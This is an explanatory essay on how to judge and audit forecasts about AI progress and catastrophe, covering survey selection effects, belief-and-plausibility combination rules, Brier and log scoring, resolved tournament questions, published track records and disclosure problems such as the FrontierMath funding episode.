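No averaging rule can correct for people who never answered. About 17% of the AI researchers contacted for the 2022 survey responded, and their mean estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment was 15.7%. If the other 83% had responded with a mean estimate of 5%, the mean for everyone contacted would have been 6.8%. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its future, which would push the published figure up. But nobody knows what the others would have said, and some may have skipped the survey because they were busy rather than unconcerned.

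People also choose their fields, and those who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to work on it, so AI researchers' timelines may be too early. Those who fear a catastrophe have more reason to work on safety, so safety researchers' risk estimates may be too high. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the collaboration added that safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. Selection can also lower risk estimates, because someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to help build it and so be missing from surveys of the people who do.

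Selection continued during the tournament, when 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which might make them more receptive to arguments for high risk. Superforecasters may have the opposite bias. They earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where predicting little change is usually accurate. One participant recalled that many of them suspected recent AI progress was hype. The superforecasters made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

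Social ties among forecasters reduce the value of a large group, even when it isn't known which way they bias the forecasts. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. If the 89 experts' errors had a correlation of 0.3, averaging their forecasts would reduce error about as much as averaging three independent ones. The background material on AI risk also listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, so participants may have started from the same figure even if they had never met. Superforecasters have common habits and training, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation either.

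More of these arguments suggest that experts' estimates are too high than too low, but nobody has measured how much any of them matters. Organisers could start by comparing experts who have ties to the effective altruism movement with those who don't, and by paying a random sample of non-respondents to answer.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks a single probability is the wrong thing to collect in the first place, because it mixes randomness with ignorance. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn distinguishes three questions about the next roll:

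- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? You know of one star on six sides, so your *Belief* is 1/6.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only two sides are definitely blank, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6.
- How probable is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

Lohn's three-way split of an expert's confidence about AI can be written as three numbers, with ignorance last. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. The two experts in the earlier example, written as [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], have the same probability of 25%. The first expert's Belief and Plausibility are both 25%, while the second's Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%.

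The triplets could also reveal what people disagree about. Lohn shows that the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% are compatible with the same Belief of 0.05%. In that case the two groups would agree on the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Nobody asked either group for triplets, so this is only a possibility.

Lohn combines two independent experts by multiplying each part of one expert's triplet by each part of the other's. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and the other 20%, and the remainder for both is ignorance. At least one expert's evidence points to catastrophe unless both are ignorant, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If the remainder is instead evidence against catastrophe, the experts contradict each other in 29% of the combinations, weighted by probability. *Dempster's rule* discards those combinations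 and rescales the others, while *Yager's rule* counts them as ignorance. *Logarithmic pooling* is for experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. It takes a geometric mean of each part and rescales the total to 1, so it matches the geometric mean of odds when there is no ignorance.

| What the rest of each expert's confidence means | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
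|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

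The same 15% and 20% can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Asking experts for full triplets would remove some of this freedom, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule and decide how reliable each expert is. Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always best and that some give paradoxical results. In a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure of meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. Dempster's rule gives the tumour 100%, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

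The second row of the table also depends on a hidden assumption. Bayes' theorem gives 4.2% if the two experts had independent evidence and both started at 50%, in which case each had found reasons to lower the estimate. If they had both started at 1%, their estimates of 15% and 20% would mean that each had found separate evidence for a catastrophe, and the combined probability would be 81%. An analyst would need to know the experts' starting points, which the triplets don't include.

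Lohn writes that the order in which an analyst adds experts to a logarithmic pool doesn't matter, but this is true only if each number is weighted by how many experts it represents. If the combined estimate and the new expert's estimate get equal weight at each step, pooling estimates of 1%, 10% and 50% gives 15.5% when the 50% estimate is added last and 5.5% when the 1% estimate is added last.

Analysts must also choose how to turn a triplet back into a probability. Lohn divides the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of both certainties, which in effect assumes that the unseen sides of the die resemble the seen ones. Another common method splits the ignorance evenly, which gives 42% for the star instead of 33%, and almost 50% for the very ignorant expert instead of 25%. Almost any poorly understood danger has a high Plausibility, so a minister who hears that a catastrophe is 99.7% plausible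 may take drastic action on very little evidence.

The easiest part of Lohn's proposal to carry out is probably the most useful. Policymakers would ask each expert for a probability and also for the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe. An auditor would learn much more from those answers than from the probability alone, even without a rule for combining them. But experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, and standard measures such as the Brier score can't be used to score Belief or Plausibility.

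Experts can also convey some of their ignorance by saying how much their probability estimates might change. In the adversarial collaboration, a sceptic guessed there was about a 50% chance that they would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic then realised that this meant the current forecast was too low, and raised it tenfold.

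## Calibration and the record so far

The sceptic who raised a forecast tenfold had checked it against their own expectations. Checking forecasts against outcomes is a harder test, and enough forecasts about AI have now reached their target dates to begin doing so.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. One event can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, and even ten are weak evidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events a 70% chance each will see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time.

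### How to score a probability

Calibration alone doesn't make someone a useful forecaster. Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 50% is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown which events are more likely. A second forecaster gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 50, of which five happen. This forecaster is equally well calibrated and far more informative. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes the Brier score as reflecting both calibration and how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.25 and the second's is 0.09, where lower is better.

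The *logarithmic score* looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log penalty, if it happens | Log penalty, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
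| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

Under both rules, forecasters expect the smallest penalty if they report what they believe. Someone who believes 70% expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%. The rules differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it 0%, the Brier penalty is hardly worse than for a forecast of 1%, but the log penalty is infinite, and no later forecasts can offset it.

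Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some sets are easier than others. Some organisers also add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score. Comparing people who answered the same questions is safer. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores from forecasting tournaments of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

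### Track records and rare disasters

A forecaster can exaggerate every rare danger a thousandfold and still have an excellent Brier score. A 1% forecast for an event that doesn't happen loses 0.0001 points, so 1,000 such forecasts lose 0.1 points in total. That is less than the loss from a single 40% forecast for an event that doesn't happen.

One real forecast of this kind can soon be scored. In early 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of some population of AI systems by the end of the year. If they don't, the forecast will receive a Brier penalty of 0.000025. A forecast of one in a billion would receive a penalty of almost zero, which is a negligible improvement.

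Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use a thought experiment to show how weak the test is. Two forecasters answer separate sets of questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One of them knows every true probability and reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. For the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule. The calculation goes like this:

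1. Only 1% of the events have a true probability below 1%, so the two approaches differ on only one question in 100.
2. On those questions, the better forecaster's expected advantage is around 0.01 points under the log rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule.
3. Averaged over all the questions, the advantage shrinks to around 0.0001 and 0.000001.
4. Luck makes the score on each question vary, with a variance of about 0.1. The effect of luck on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts. Getting it well below 0.0001 takes about a hundred million forecasts, and getting it well below 0.000001 takes about a trillion.

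Most of the luck comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical except on the rare events, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Asking only about rare events would help even more. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, their forecasts implied only a 5% chance of that result.

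So an auditor could catch someone who exaggerates rare risks in general. Checking estimates of AI catastrophe is harder, because nobody can collect 300 independent opportunities for AI to cause one, and a record on bank failures or volcanic eruptions helps only if the skill carries over. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who predicts elections very accurately and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. That person's record on elections is no reason to believe the announcement.

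They also argue that scoring rules encourage high risk estimates, because the log penalty for underestimating a rare event has no upper limit and an uncertain forecaster would therefore do best to report the higher end of their range. This is only partly right. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report the average, 0.505%, under both the log and Brier rules. That is about fifty times the lower figure and about half the higher one, but it is the correct probability given those beliefs, so neither rule distorts the estimate. The log rule does penalize underestimates more heavily. Reporting one in a million when the truth is 1% adds about eight times as much to the expected penalty as reporting 1% when the truth is one in a million. Under the Brier rule, the two errors add the same amount.

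### Rewarding people for predicting one another

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring, which pays people to predict one another's answers. Researchers have tested this method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the case for the method assumes that forecasters get closer to the truth by working harder and that they have no better way to guess what others will say. Both assumptions are plausible for the effects of a lockdown, where there are data to study, but doubtful for extinction caused by AI, because people can study the question for months without finding evidence that settles it. The tournament's results have also been public since 2023, so participants in a repeat could start from the old medians.

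The incentive can even discourage participants from reporting what they have learned. Suppose the reward depends on how close a forecast is to the other participants' median, and one participant finds a good new argument for putting the risk at 5%. If they expect everyone else to stay near the superforecasters' published 0.38%, they will earn more by reporting 0.38%. The tournament's separate prizes for helpful reasoning gave participants some reason to share such arguments. But if a second tournament produced a narrower range of estimates, an auditor couldn't tell whether participants had learned more about AI or had become better at predicting each other's answers. Asking a random half of them for their own beliefs, with no reward for agreement, would help distinguish these explanations.

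### Early predictions and researcher surveys

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, but few of the early predictions can be scored, because most gave a date without a probability. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong (not J. Scott Armstrong, who compiled the forecasting principles) and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions. More than a third put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and many people took this as proof that expertise in AI was worthless for predicting timelines.

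That second finding came from a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, pointed out that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that described how each person made their prediction, and they agreed that the result was wrong. The clustering at 15 to 25 years is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that everyone was guessing. Someone who thinks AI is 200 years away has little reason to publish a prediction, so collections like this one contain too many early dates.

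The researcher surveys are easier to check because they also asked about narrower milestones. In the first, in 2016, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that AI could write a good high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT could do this by the end of 2022. Researchers did not expect AI to routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until around 2060, which now looks decades too late. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

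An auditor who counts such cases must allow for a timing bias. If the researchers were calibrated, about half the milestones should arrive before their median dates and half after. A milestone with a median of 2060 can already have arrived early, but it cannot count as late until 2060. In the first decade or two, the list of surprises will therefore be mostly early arrivals, even if the forecasts were good. A fairer count would include only milestones whose median dates have passed.

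### The tournament's resolved questions

The most careful outcome check so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (a count that seems to treat each date as a separate question). Participants had made these forecasts in 2022. On AI, both groups expected too little progress. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

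| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

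If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The participants had some warning. In 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI's progress on MATH, and the forecasters expected a top score of 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, which became public just as the tournament was starting.

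The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions. Multiplying the ratios of their probabilities gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which is valid only if the four questions were independent. A single mistake, such as expecting language models to stop improving, would produce all four misses. If the questions all measure the same thing, the evidence is closer to the ratio for a single question, between two and four to one.

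The superforecasters made up the difference on other questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, but the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

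Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

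This is awkward for both sides of the AI debate, because always predicting no change would have done reasonably well on the whole set of questions but failed badly on the ones about AI. AI was the subject where change mattered most, and someone who had learned from the whole set to expect little change would have been least prepared for it.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public had likewise underestimated recent progress the most. But some forecasters have expected AI to advance faster than it did.

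*AI 2027* graded its own predictions for 2025 early in 2026. The review found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, so a year's worth of predicted progress was taking about 18 months. It judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. One exception was the top American company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario had put at three to nine months and the review put at two months or less.

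The 65% depends on how the authors combined the results. They first averaged within categories such as computing power, which accounted for seven of the 15 measurable predictions, and then across categories. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They had reasons for their choice, and it made their forecast look worse, but they were still grading their own predictions. Some of the descriptive predictions were also easy. The authors admitted that one, about how developers train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it.

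In December 2024 Cotra registered forecasts for the end of 2025 that turned out to be too high on almost every benchmark and much too low on revenue. The exception among the benchmarks was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% a week after Cotra registered the forecasts. Cotra expected the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Part of that error may have come from the starting figure supplied with the question. If the true figure was $6.4 billion, as a friend of Cotra's estimated, the same proportional growth would have led to about $24 billion.

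For 2026, Cotra listed five things that AI probably still wouldn't be able to do by December, and expected to be right about four of them. One was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science would publish. AI solved a famous problem in September, so this forecast is the most likely of the five to be wrong. If Cotra gave AI a 20% chance of writing such a paper, the miss would have a Brier score of 0.64. Cotra also soon judged the time-horizon forecast much too conservative. Cotra therefore expected too much of AI in 2025 and too little in 2026, and an auditor who lowered the 2026 forecasts because of the 2025 results would have made them worse.

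Scoring a model's inputs as well as its final date can reveal errors before transformative AI arrives, as Cotra's older biological anchors model shows. In a later review, the blogger Scott Alexander found that the model had been nearly right about hardware prices and developers' spending. But it had assumed that better algorithms would improve efficiency by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65.

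### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually supply the best record of AI forecasts, because its questions have dates and written resolution criteria. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves. The organisers recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their answers in writing. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

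One question in the second wave was whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

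Within a year, in September 2026, OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents to a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. If that settles the 2040 question, a forecast of 81% scores 0.036 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49.

Strictly, the question hasn't resolved. The rules require credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI has found a solution, or that humans have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Without such reports, the answer is "No", whatever mathematicians think. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without it. This test could matter here, because the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes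 announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. The question can resolve "Yes" whether AI found the solution or substantially helped humans find it.

Timing is a bigger obstacle, because Clay awards a prize only after the solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have broadly accepted it. OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the prize, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write up the panel's results, noticed the two-year rule before the proof existed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave only a 2% probability for 2027 because of that rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The panel's criteria don't mention the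 award, though, so if Clay announced next year that the problem was solved without awarding the prize, careful readers could disagree about whether that met the criteria.

The possible Brier scores show how much depends on this. The first three rows use the quartiles and median at each date, which need not belong to the same person:

| Forecaster | Forecasts for 2027, 2030, 2040 | 2027 if yes / no | 2030 if yes / no | 2040 if yes |
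|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of experts | 3%, 10%, 30% | 0.94 / 0.001 | 0.81 / 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Median expert | 10%, 20%, 60% | 0.81 / 0.01 | 0.64 / 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Upper quartile of experts | 20%, 50%, 81% | 0.64 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.036 |
| Mayland | 2%, 40%, 80% | 0.96 / 0.0004 | 0.36 / 0.16 | 0.04 |

If Clay confirms the solution in 2029, the upper quartile has the best total score over the three dates, 0.33, compared with 0.40 for Mayland. But in the only previous case, the Poincaré conjecture, Clay took more than seven years after publication to confirm the solution. If it takes that long again, Mayland has the best total, 0.20. The ranking of these two forecasts would then depend on how long Clay takes rather than on anything to do with AI.

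The scores for 2040 also make everyone look more accurate than they were, because they ignore how early the solution came. Spread evenly over the 15 years, an 81% chance would have put only about 5% on the first year, and a 30% chance about 2%. Almost nobody on the panel seems to have expected the solution so soon. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter criteria, requiring AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median prediction of 17 forecasters on that question was December 2035.

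The experts' written reasons are more informative than the scores. Many experts with high forecasts cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They had the right problem and roughly the right date, but a different company solved it. Experts with low forecasts often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or argued that AI would need an entirely new design to produce deep new ideas. The second argument turned out to be wrong, at least for this problem. Others relied on Clay's waiting period, which was a good reason for a low forecast for 2027 but can't explain a 30% forecast for 2040.

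One question can't show who is calibrated. About three in ten of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 30% should happen, and this may have been one of them. The people at 81% gave the outcome 2.7 times the probability that the people at 30% did. If an auditor had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better judges of AI's progress in mathematics, the result would raise the 81% group's chance from 50% to 73%.

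### From capabilities to risk

It is much less clear whether the same result should make anyone trust the first group's estimates of AI risk, though there are some reasons to think it should. Estimates of risk depend partly on when powerful AI will arrive, and a person who has repeatedly misjudged AI's abilities is probably misjudging that too. Good forecasting habits, such as revising often and looking for reasons one might be wrong, might help on any question. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that people who have predicted AI milestones well are more likely to predict later ones well.

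They don't think it extends to extinction, however. The argument for catastrophe also depends on whether developers can control a system more capable than they are and whether people could shut it down, and a forecaster can predict benchmark scores perfectly without knowing either. Success at predicting capabilities may also come from temperament. Someone who always expects dramatic change will look skilful for as long as AI is changing dramatically, and may estimate a high risk of catastrophe for the same reason, in which case their record would be no evidence about the risk.

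When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate for extinction caused by AI rose only to 1%, a third of the experts' 3%. This suggests that someone who thought they had been wrong only about AGI's arrival should correct their estimate to no more than 1%. A bigger correction would need evidence that whatever made people underestimate AI's progress also makes them underestimate its danger. Assuming that things mostly stay the same could cause both errors, but nobody has measured whether it does.

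In the only direct test, the Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

This doesn't prove that accuracy and risk views are unrelated, because the test might well have missed a modest link, although it could have detected a strong one. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, and luck affects anyone's score on so few. About 110 people finished the tournament, and in a group that size a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to stand out from chance. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only about 0.16, which is too small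 to distinguish from chance.

Still, the result weakens a common argument for the lower estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor write that anyone who gives weight to the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because research has found that forecasting experts predict better than subject experts. In this tournament the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the subject experts were more accurate on AI. This removes one reason for treating the superforecasters' 0.38% as the default, though it doesn't justify adopting the experts' 3%.

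More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by less than 1.1 to one.

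## Disclosure, incentives and independence

People will act on most AI forecasts before anyone can score them, so outsiders have to judge a forecast largely by what its makers publish about it. Armstrong and colleagues want forecasters to disclose all their data and methods and to explain how they chose them. They think even the possibility of an audit makes forecasters more careful. An outsider who wants to reproduce or score an AI forecast needs the following:

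| What to disclose | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact question, with any deadline and conditions | Otherwise two people could score the same forecast differently. |
| The data | Someone who repeats the work and gets another answer needs to know whether the data or the method caused the difference. |
| The method | Readers can then replace an assumption they doubt and see how far the answer moves. |
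| The code | A program may not do what its written description says. |
| Alternatives tried and dropped | The best-looking of 20 versions is weaker evidence than the only version. |
| Reasons against the forecast | Readers learn which objections the forecaster considered and what evidence should change the number. |
| Dated revisions | Otherwise a forecaster could take credit for a number adopted after the news came in. |
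| Funding and interests | An auditor can then check first the judgments that a bias would be most likely to affect. |

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 was not precise enough to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplied a tighter definition and gave the prediction a probability of about 6% under it. Anthropic never agreed to that definition, so if the prediction fails by Redwood's standard, the company can still say it meant something else.

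Saks points out that few forecasters could list every alternative they dropped. Reasons against a forecast are easier to supply, and writing them down may improve the forecast. Armstrong and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who wrote one reason why their answer might be wrong made errors 4% smaller, while writing a reason in its favour had little effect.

Forecasters may also need to say how they used AI. Sarma and colleagues state that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus drafted most of their review, while people directed, checked and revised it. This disclosure gives readers more reason to check the review's definitions and figures against the original sources.

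### What different forecasters publish

| Estimate | What outsiders can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Survey (Grace and colleagues) | The wording of each question, how many people answered it and how the answers differed | Why respondents gave those answers |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Questions, group medians, teams' written rationales and scores on resolved questions | Often, how participants got from an argument to a number |
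| AI Futures Model | An interactive version, the forecasters' parameters, and dated changes to the parameters and code | Private estimates and company data behind some parameters |
| Written argument (Carlsmith) | Six premises, a probability and reasons for each, and reviewers' objections | The evidence behind the first probability, and the reasons for the later rise to over 10% |
| Number given in a statement (Irving) | The number and the event | The deadline, method and data |

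The AI Futures Model is the easiest of these to recalculate. Its builders launched it with a website where readers can try their own assumptions (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project also separated the model's results from each forecaster's personal adjustments. For example, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

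But a calculation that anyone can repeat may rest on evidence that outsiders can't check. The update includes a simple model based on *uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that AI will have automated coding when uplift reaches 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the model's date for automated coding is May 2028.

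The starting figure of 2 is a compromise between very different measurements. An internal survey of Anthropic's staff in April gave an average of 4, and a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. Starting from 4 moves the date to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 moves it to May 2029. Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their gains. METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

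Anthropic's surveys also suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. According to a note in the update, the first figure is a median from the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. Part of the apparent growth may come from that change. Readers can spot the problem only because the forecasters disclosed it, and no one but Anthropic can repeat the surveys consistently.

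### An error that outsiders found, and a number they can't check

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* published their code and offered to pay people who found mistakes. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, received $500 each. Fixing one bug that titotal found would have pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections together, including a few of the forecasters' own, moved Eli Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. They cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

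Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the errors in it. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had experimented with the same program. They distrusted its superexponential curve enough to set the curve's probability to about zero, but missed several other problems that titotal later found. The bounty probably helped, since reading someone else's code carefully is slow work.

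Hidden errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early. According to the reply to titotal, Davidson's takeoff model also seems to have had some badly wrong parameters, and correcting them moved its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

Irving's estimate of a 50% chance of human extinction circulated without a deadline, steps or data. An outsider can confirm little beyond the fact that Irving said it. If the estimate rested on a mistake as large as the one in *AI 2027*, there would be no calculation in which to find it. Estimates published without their reasoning have an unfair advantage, because critics can list faults in detail only when they can see the work. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a longer list of known errors as a sign of a worse forecast.

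### The FrontierMath episode

Forecasts also rest on data that other people produce, such as scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Soon after Cotra registered her forecasts for 2025, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a jump from earlier scores. Fortune (2025) reported that the public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

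In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor wrote that most contributors had believed the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. Epoch AI gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* in January 2025. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50 that Epoch AI was setting aside. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming OpenAI publicly, but it did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Many contributors didn't know this.

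None of this shows that o3's score was wrong. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported it accurately, but told contributors and readers that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the set-aside problems. Even that test would give only a rough estimate, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems will usually score between about 13% and 37% on a set of 50. That is precise enough to confirm a large jump from 2%, but not to confirm the exact score.

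The delay still mattered to forecasters. Anyone who revised a timeline in December because of the jump was relying on a result OpenAI had reported itself, and didn't yet know that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers. If they had known, they might have revised it less or waited for an independent test.

Disclosure has since improved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses OpenAI's funding and access, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the disclosure beside the data. Epoch AI also keeps a dated list of changes. In June 2026 it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so anyone who forecasts a FrontierMath score now needs to specify the version.

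### Interests on every side

In other fields, forecasters with something to gain have made large errors in the direction that benefited them. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study of 62 large rail projects in which the median forecast of first-year demand was 96% too high. Telling forecasters about their bias may not help much. In a study of pharmaceutical sales, experts raised a statistical model's forecasts 57% of the time. After learning that they were too optimistic, the experts still did so 54% of the time.

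AI company leaders can gain from short timelines, which attract investors and staff. They can also gain from playing down the risk, which reassures customers and weakens the case for regulation. Yet some of the starkest warnings come from company employees such as Hubinger, though a cynic could call these advertising for how powerful the products are. Self-interest can therefore explain both high and low estimates, so an auditor can't use it as a reason to prefer either.

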